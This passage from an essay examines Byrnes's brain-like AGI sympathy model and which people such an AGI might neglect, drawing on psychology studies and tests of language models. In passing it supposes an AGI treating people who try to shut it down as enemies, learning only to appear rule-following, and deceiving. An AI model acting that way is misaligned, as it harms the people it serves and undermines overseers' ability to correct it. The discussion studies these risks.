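The optimist replies that people also act well out of pride. Some try to act in ways that Jesus or a fictional character would approve of, and they can't manipulate a fictional character into approving. Byrnes hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with opinions he is sure are right. He concludes that this kind of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

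Animals are a useful test of these arguments because they can't expose or shame anyone who mistreats them. The scale of factory farming supports the pessimist. But some people give up meat on principle, and many look after animals when nobody is watching, as the optimist would expect. Approval may also help explain why people treat dogs so well, since owners often feel that a dog looks at them with affection, and few people feel that a chicken does.

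### Can likeness to oneself be enough?

An AGI that could feel something like pain might come to care about human pain because the two are similar, so engineers might not need to design detectors. Byrnes thinks this would work only for a while.

He gives the example of a spider. Suppose people got a punishment signal in the brain only when they could see a spider. At first they would also be uneasy about a spider they couldn't see, because the two situations are similar. But no punishment would follow, so they would learn that the unseen spider was fine, and they could feel better just by closing their eyes.

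The same would happen with sympathy. A system that disliked its own pain might at first dislike seeing someone else hurt, but it would feel no pain itself, so it would learn to tell the two situations apart and stop caring. For sympathy to last, the reward itself must respond to the other person's suffering. In Byrnes's model, the learned predictors make this possible.

Researchers who work on self-other overlap are more optimistic about likeness. To reduce deception, they train language models further so that the models' internal activity is more similar when they process information about themselves and about others. A supporter could answer Byrnes that a system learns to separate itself from others only if nothing in its training discourages this, so training that penalised the separation might make the overlap last.

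Byrnes's own model also uses overlap, because it applies a predictor trained on one's own feelings to someone else's. To preserve that overlap, the model turns off learning while the predictor is responding to the other person. Otherwise the predictor would learn that other people's feelings don't match one's own bodily state, and would stop responding to them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what could preserve an overlap as an AGI keeps learning.

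Experiments on current language models can't easily settle this. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so any overlap they trained into it has little chance to wear away. A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran. It would also need to distinguish itself from others, for example to know whether its own hand or someone else's was on a hot stove.

### Sympathy for the unfamiliar

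The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of sympathy that depends much less on likeness. The first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* discusses the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. The filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus, which eventually rides on his hand. Carlsmith admires how gently Foster approaches an animal so unlike himself. He suggests that even humans and aliens would have something in common, because they find themselves in the same world without having made it, and he thinks this is enough for "at least a seed of sympathy".

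Carlsmith warns against assuming that the sympathy is mutual. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them and refusing to carry bear spray, until a bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith thinks that Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but that neither bears nor AIs are humans in costumes.

He writes mainly about how people should regard AIs. But an AGI with this kind of sympathy could care about people without finding them familiar, so it might wrongly exclude fewer of them than an AGI that relied on faces and voices.

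It is hard to see how engineers could build such an attitude. Carlsmith describes how a thoughtful person might feel but does not propose a reward function. Foster may have been responding to cues, since the octopus reached out and touched him. Sympathy for everything that shares our world would extend to bacteria, which might leave an AGI with little reason to put people first.

Carlsmith also points out that companies will train AIs to seem human, and that AIs may have reasons to seem more human than they are. This is a problem for Byrnes's detectors because an AGI that responds to human voices and faces could also sympathise with another AI that has a human voice and an animated face. The reader who objected in 2022 might then be right that AGIs would be kind to one another, although not because they recognised their own kind.

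### How good is the comparison with animals?

Human instincts are only one influence on how people treat animals, so laws and farming practices are an unreliable guide to what those instincts would do in an AGI. The surveys of sympathy are more direct evidence, and they fit Byrnes's view that people respond to perceptible cues. The crowd's pity for Pompey's elephants, which gestured and wailed, also fits this view.

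American laboratory law, in contrast, provides little evidence about instincts. No inborn detector would distinguish a wild house mouse from one bred for research, so human social instincts alone wouldn't lead an AGI to make that distinction.

Looking after people could still conflict with an AGI's other goals, because it would use resources that the AGI could put toward those goals. Pigs have faces and squeal when they are hurt, yet people confine and kill them for food that most people could do without. An AGI could likewise respond to people as people and still give their welfare too little weight.

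Strengthening Sympathy Reward would not solve this. Byrnes expects an AGI driven by sympathy alone would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. If its sympathy were too weak, the AGI would behave as if it had none. He thinks there must be a workable range in between, but doesn't know where it is.

There are also reasons to expect an AGI to treat people better than people treat animals. Lawmakers rarely see the animals their laws affect, and they have to answer to industries. An AGI might deal with people directly and face no lobbying, though one working for a company might adopt the company's priorities. Unlike animals, people can also explain what they want and argue for it.

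The British decision on lobsters is also encouraging, because lobsters have few of the cues that usually prompt sympathy. It supports Byrnes's view that learning can widen a moral circle beyond what the detectors alone would produce. But the decision cost the fishing industry nothing, so it doesn't show that people will pay much to protect an animal once they accept that it matters.

If designers aimed the detectors at humans, people would fit an AGI's template much better than lobsters fit ours. How people treat one another would then be a closer comparison than how they treat animals, though it is not entirely reassuring. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as one example of a false negative. Slave owners could see their slaves' faces and hear their voices, but they had a financial reason to ignore the suffering.

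## Which people might such an AGI fail to protect?

Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail, and each suggests people whom a brain-like AGI might neglect. Nobody has built such an AGI, so any list of those people is an inference from his model. But psychologists have measured similar failures between humans, and their findings help show which of these failures to take seriously.

### People the detectors miss

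Suppose engineers gave an AGI detectors for faces, voices and gaits, and trained them mostly on typical examples. The detectors might not respond to someone with severe facial burns or a paralysed face. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face and shortens the stride, so it could weaken two cues at once. Someone using a wheelchair has no gait to detect, and a deaf person who signs may make few speech sounds.

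Lacking one cue might do a person little harm, because any of the others could trigger the same reflex. Someone with a burned face, for example, can still have a voice. The people most at risk would be those who lack several cues at once, such as a paralysed patient who cannot speak. Humans can misjudge such people too. In Birch's example, doctors wrongly took a patient, Kate Bainbridge, for unconscious.

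Detecting a face is also not enough if attention then goes to a deformity, or if, in another of Byrnes's examples, the observer sees the person as an automaton that moves without wanting anything. The review *A Process Account of Dehumanization* describes a similar result. In men with hostile sexist attitudes, a brain region that people use to think about others responded less to sexualised images of women.

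It is harder to say whether an AGI would protect people it knew only through text or records. If its social reflex extended to absent friends, as in Byrnes's model, it might also respond to a stranger whose letter it reads, but reading a row in a spreadsheet is much less like meeting someone. An AGI that managed hospital waiting lists or benefit claims would know most people only as rows, and its records would not include people not yet born.

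Byrnes suggests that an AGI could learn to recognise human emotions by watching a lot of YouTube. It might then misread people who rarely appear in online videos, or whose culture expresses grief or pain differently. It could also conclude that someone who hides their pain is doing well. *Social drives 1* points out that skilled actors can exploit sympathy by projecting feelings, and care that goes to them may not reach people who suffer quietly.

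### Brain scans and homeless people

The best-known evidence that people can fail to respond to other humans as humans comes from *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (Harris and Fiske, 2006). The researchers scanned the brains of ten Princeton students as they looked at 48 photographs of eight social groups and chose which of four emotions each picture made them feel. They focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually more active when people think about a person than about an object.

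They reported a significant response in this region to every kind of group except homeless people and drug addicts, who instead activated areas linked to disgust and fear. In a companion study, 12 students looked at objects, such as an overflowing toilet, and the region mostly did not respond. The table gives the strength of response in the part of the region that all three other kinds of photograph activated.

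| Emotion | Groups in the photographs | Peak response (t value) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | 3.96 | 0.47 |
| Envy | Rich people, business professionals | 4.27 | 0.50 |
| Pity | Elderly people, disabled people | 3.55 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | 2.79 | 0.30 |

The response to homeless people and addicts was smaller than the others, but not zero. It fell short of the researchers' strict threshold, and with ten participants a modest difference can decide which results pass. The comparison also favours the other groups, because the responses to those groups determined which part of the region was measured. The pictures of homeless people and addicts also differed from the rest in visual complexity, which might have affected the scans.

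The same two researchers reported the reduced response again in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, but that is not an independent replication. The scans are therefore weak evidence that the students saw homeless people as less than human, but better evidence that some groups get a weaker social response than others.

Disabled people did produce a clear response, which is mildly reassuring about people whose bodies look unusual. However, *Moral violations lead to demeaning* cites research in which people denied that disabled people have much emotional depth, so an observer can recognise someone as a person and still underestimate what they feel.

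### People who seem unimportant

In Byrnes's formula, sympathy for someone shrinks when dealing with them feels unimportant. In humans, this reduces sympathy for strangers, people far away and people with little power. If importance to an AGI depended on how much a person could help or hinder it, a very capable AGI might find few people important besides its owners and programmers, and so have less sympathy for almost everyone else.

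Engineers could make the AGI give every person a minimum level of importance. This would depart from human instincts, and they would have to keep the minimum low enough that sympathy did not overwhelm the AGI's other motives.

People can also overlook suffering because they don't recognise its cause. *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize* describes a South African study in which 125 White participants rated their concern for people in three scenarios. When the scenario involved structural racism, meaning disadvantage caused more by institutions than by one person's actions, they reported more concern for a White person (5.17) than for a Black person (2.90). When it involved one person treating another unjustly, they reported more concern for the Black person (5.85) than for the White person (2.40).

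The scenarios differed in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the cause. But an AGI that learned about suffering from videos of quarrels and accidents might likewise miss harm without a visible culprit, such as a slow loss of income or a polluted water supply.

Sympathy can also harm the people it reaches. Byrnes thinks people tend to want for others what they would like themselves. An AGI that made this mistake might serve typical people well but badly misjudge someone with unusual tastes, or someone who finds meaning in a struggle that looks like misery from the outside.

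### People the AGI sees as enemies

An AGI with a setting that marks people as friends or enemies could do more damage than an indifferent one, because it would find an enemy's suffering rewarding. It might come to see people as enemies if they tried to shut it down, campaigned against it or belonged to a country at war with its owners.

In *(Not) part of the team*, researchers in South Africa assigned about 60 participants to an invented team, the Eagles, and told them about painful events that happened to Eagles and to members of another team, the Leopards. Participants reported feeling much better about the Leopards' physical pain than about the Eagles'. They were also sorrier when good things happened to Leopards. This shows that even a trivial label can shift people's reactions, though feeling less bad about a rival's pain does not necessarily mean enjoying it.

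*Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* combined four studies and found that people reported more empathy for those who shared their politics. The effect size was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was larger among liberals (0.52) than among conservatives (0.36). Passing moods may widen gaps in empathy between groups. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain*, frightening pictures of animals made Chinese participants less empathetic toward people of another race in pain, although the pictures had nothing to do with the people in pain.

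Other evidence suggests that people mostly favour their own side without wishing harm on the other. Dang, Ekim and colleagues (2020) tested 99 people in *Is there prejudice from thin air?* and failed to replicate an earlier finding that anger creates automatic bias against an arbitrary group. Participants strongly favoured their own group but showed little sign of hostility to the other. The researchers thought hostility might depend on competition or conflict. The study measured automatic attitudes, not empathy, so its result doesn't contradict the study of the two teams.

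Seeing someone as less human and disliking them also seem to be separate reactions. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains while they rated how human they considered ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, and how much they disliked each one. The two ratings produced different patterns of brain activity. If Byrnes's model correctly separates these reactions, fixing one problem in an AGI would not fix the other.

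Byrnes proposes fixing the setting permanently at "friend". He thinks an AGI could still resist bullies, because sympathy for their victims would be reason enough. But he worries that an AGI may need some version of an emotion to understand it in others, so engineers might have to include a little spite, or include it only during training.

### How well does the evidence of group bias replicate?

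Early brain-imaging research found that Chinese and white students responded less to the pain of people of another race, according to *Interactions between oxytocin receptor gene and intergroup relationship on empathic neural responses*. Later researchers have pooled many such studies, and the results agree less than one might expect.

*The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 studies and found that thinking about members of one's own group more reliably involved brain regions that people use to work out what others think. But for race alone, no region responded more consistently to people's own race, and two responded more to other races. *Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias* found the opposite, with two regions responding more to people's own ethnic group and none responding more to others.

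Sng, Lim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30 studies of empathy in *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* and concluded that empathy involves several neural pathways instead of one universal mechanism. Many of the studies had only about 20 participants. Merritt and colleagues also warn that the published studies may be a biased sample and that brain activity doesn't show what someone is thinking.

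The evidence from self-reports is stronger than the evidence for any particular brain mechanism. People often say they feel more for their own group, although the South African scenarios show that circumstances can reverse this. Byrnes's plan depends less on the brain mechanism than on whether an AGI with similar drives would have the same bias, which none of these studies can test.

### People whose suffering is unpleasant to notice

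An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have a motive to look away from suffering, and when it couldn't help, looking away would be its only relief. People with incurable illnesses, long-standing grievances or problems the AGI itself had caused might therefore be most at risk.

Experiments suggest that it is easier to persuade people to feel less empathy than more. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) reports five preregistered studies with 4,776 people. In the first, Black and white Americans read a short text that described empathy as unlimited, as something people can develop, as socially expected or as a limited resource. They then read a story about a poor man of the other race, rated their sympathy and could donate part of a £1 bonus.

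Texts meant to encourage empathy generally failed to increase empathy or donations, although an earlier experiment had found that telling people empathy was unlimited worked. Telling people that empathy was limited often reduced it. A few sentences offering an excuse may be enough to weaken sympathy, and an AGI could come up with such excuses itself.

These failures may affect behaviour. *Dehumanization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an earlier study about Hurricane Katrina. In that study, people who denied that the victims felt emotions such as anguish and remorse said they were less likely to volunteer to help. The causation could run either way, since people who don't want to help may find it convenient to think that victims feel less.

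### People who are expensive to protect

The US Act covers wild house mice but not the purpose-bred ones that laboratories depend on, so recognising an animal does not guarantee its protection. An AGI could similarly recognise everyone as human and still neglect the people whose protection would require it to give up the most. They might live on land it would otherwise use for power stations, do dangerous work in its supply chain or need expensive lifelong care.

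Human law has done this to people too. The US Constitution once counted an enslaved person as three fifths of a person when setting each state's seats in Congress and its share of certain taxes. Harris and Fiske cite this clause as a sign that lawmakers saw slaves as less than human, but slaveholding states wanted slaves to count in full toward their seats. Those states were willing to count slaves as people to gain power in Congress, even though their laws treated slaves as property when protecting them would have been costly.

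Better detectors would not help in such cases. An AGI would need to give people's welfare enough weight to accept the burden of protecting them, and its designers would have to prevent it from redefining whose welfare counts whenever that burden grew.

### What tests of current language models show

Researchers can already test whether AI systems value people unequally. The results are only indirect evidence about brain-like AGI, because language models learn mainly from text and have no detectors for faces or voices.

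Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, calculated "exchange rates" between lives. They inferred from a model's choices how strongly it preferred outcomes such as saving a given number of people in one country, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

Because utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, each extra life adds less than the one before. The model values two numbers of lives equally when their utilities are equal. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

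This ranking doesn't fit the idea that an AI favours people like its makers, since an American company built GPT-4o. It suggests training can produce a ranking that nobody intended. Language models have also shown bias by species. As noted earlier, they judge harm to animals differently depending on whether people eat them.

However, the size of an exchange rate depends a lot on the curve. If two countries' curves have the same steepness, a, the rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. A gap of 1 gives a rate of about 2.7 when a is 1, but about 7.4 when a is 0.5. So a small preference can look like a very large difference in the value of lives if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

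*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences between countries change with the context in which people deploy it, which challenges the assumption that a model has one set of values. If preferences do shift this way, a ranking from one test may not predict how the same model would behave as, say, a medical assistant. A model that passed a fairness test could still be unfair to people in another setting. Choosing between imaginary outcomes in a test also differs from deciding who gets help.

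### Wider cues, a rule for all humans, or the capacity to suffer

Engineers could train the detectors on a much wider range of people, including people with facial differences, people who sign and people who appear only in writing. This would fit Byrnes's design most easily. But a looser detector also responds to more things that aren't people. Since chatbots write much as humans do, a cue based on text could direct sympathy to other AIs and away from the people it was meant to reach.

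Encouraging an AGI to think about people as individuals might also help. Harris and Fiske describe research in which white participants' brains showed signs of vigilance toward Black faces when they had to sort the faces into categories, but not when they had to consider each person individually. However, an AGI dealing with millions of records would have to spend more effort on each.

An explicit rule that every human counts would cover unconscious patients, strangers who appear only as spreadsheet entries, and the AGI's opponents, whatever cues they lacked. But the rule would be hard to install. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to turn a complicated idea in ordinary language into the goal of a brain-like AGI. Relying on people's approval instead might teach the AGI only to look as if it followed the rule.

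Designers would also have to decide whether to make the rule permanent. Byrnes thinks that locking in values makes an AGI brittle and rules out moral progress, while leaving them open to change makes its future behaviour hard to predict. He leans toward leaving them open and trusting the AGI to protect the values it cares about. That is risky if its moral circle is wrong from the start, because it might protect that mistake too.

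Even a permanent rule about who counts would not settle how much they count. The UK's 2022 Act, for example, covers crabs but does not itself stop a cook from boiling them alive.

An AGI that based its care on the capacity to suffer would in principle ignore appearance, nationality and usefulness, and would protect animals as well as people. But it would need evidence of suffering, and some of the people whom the detectors missed would be hard to assess for the same reasons. It might also conclude that the interests of insects outweigh those of humanity, as in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's calculation. Designers could avoid the need for evidence by telling the AGI to presume that every living human can suffer, but that would mean returning to an explicit rule about humans.
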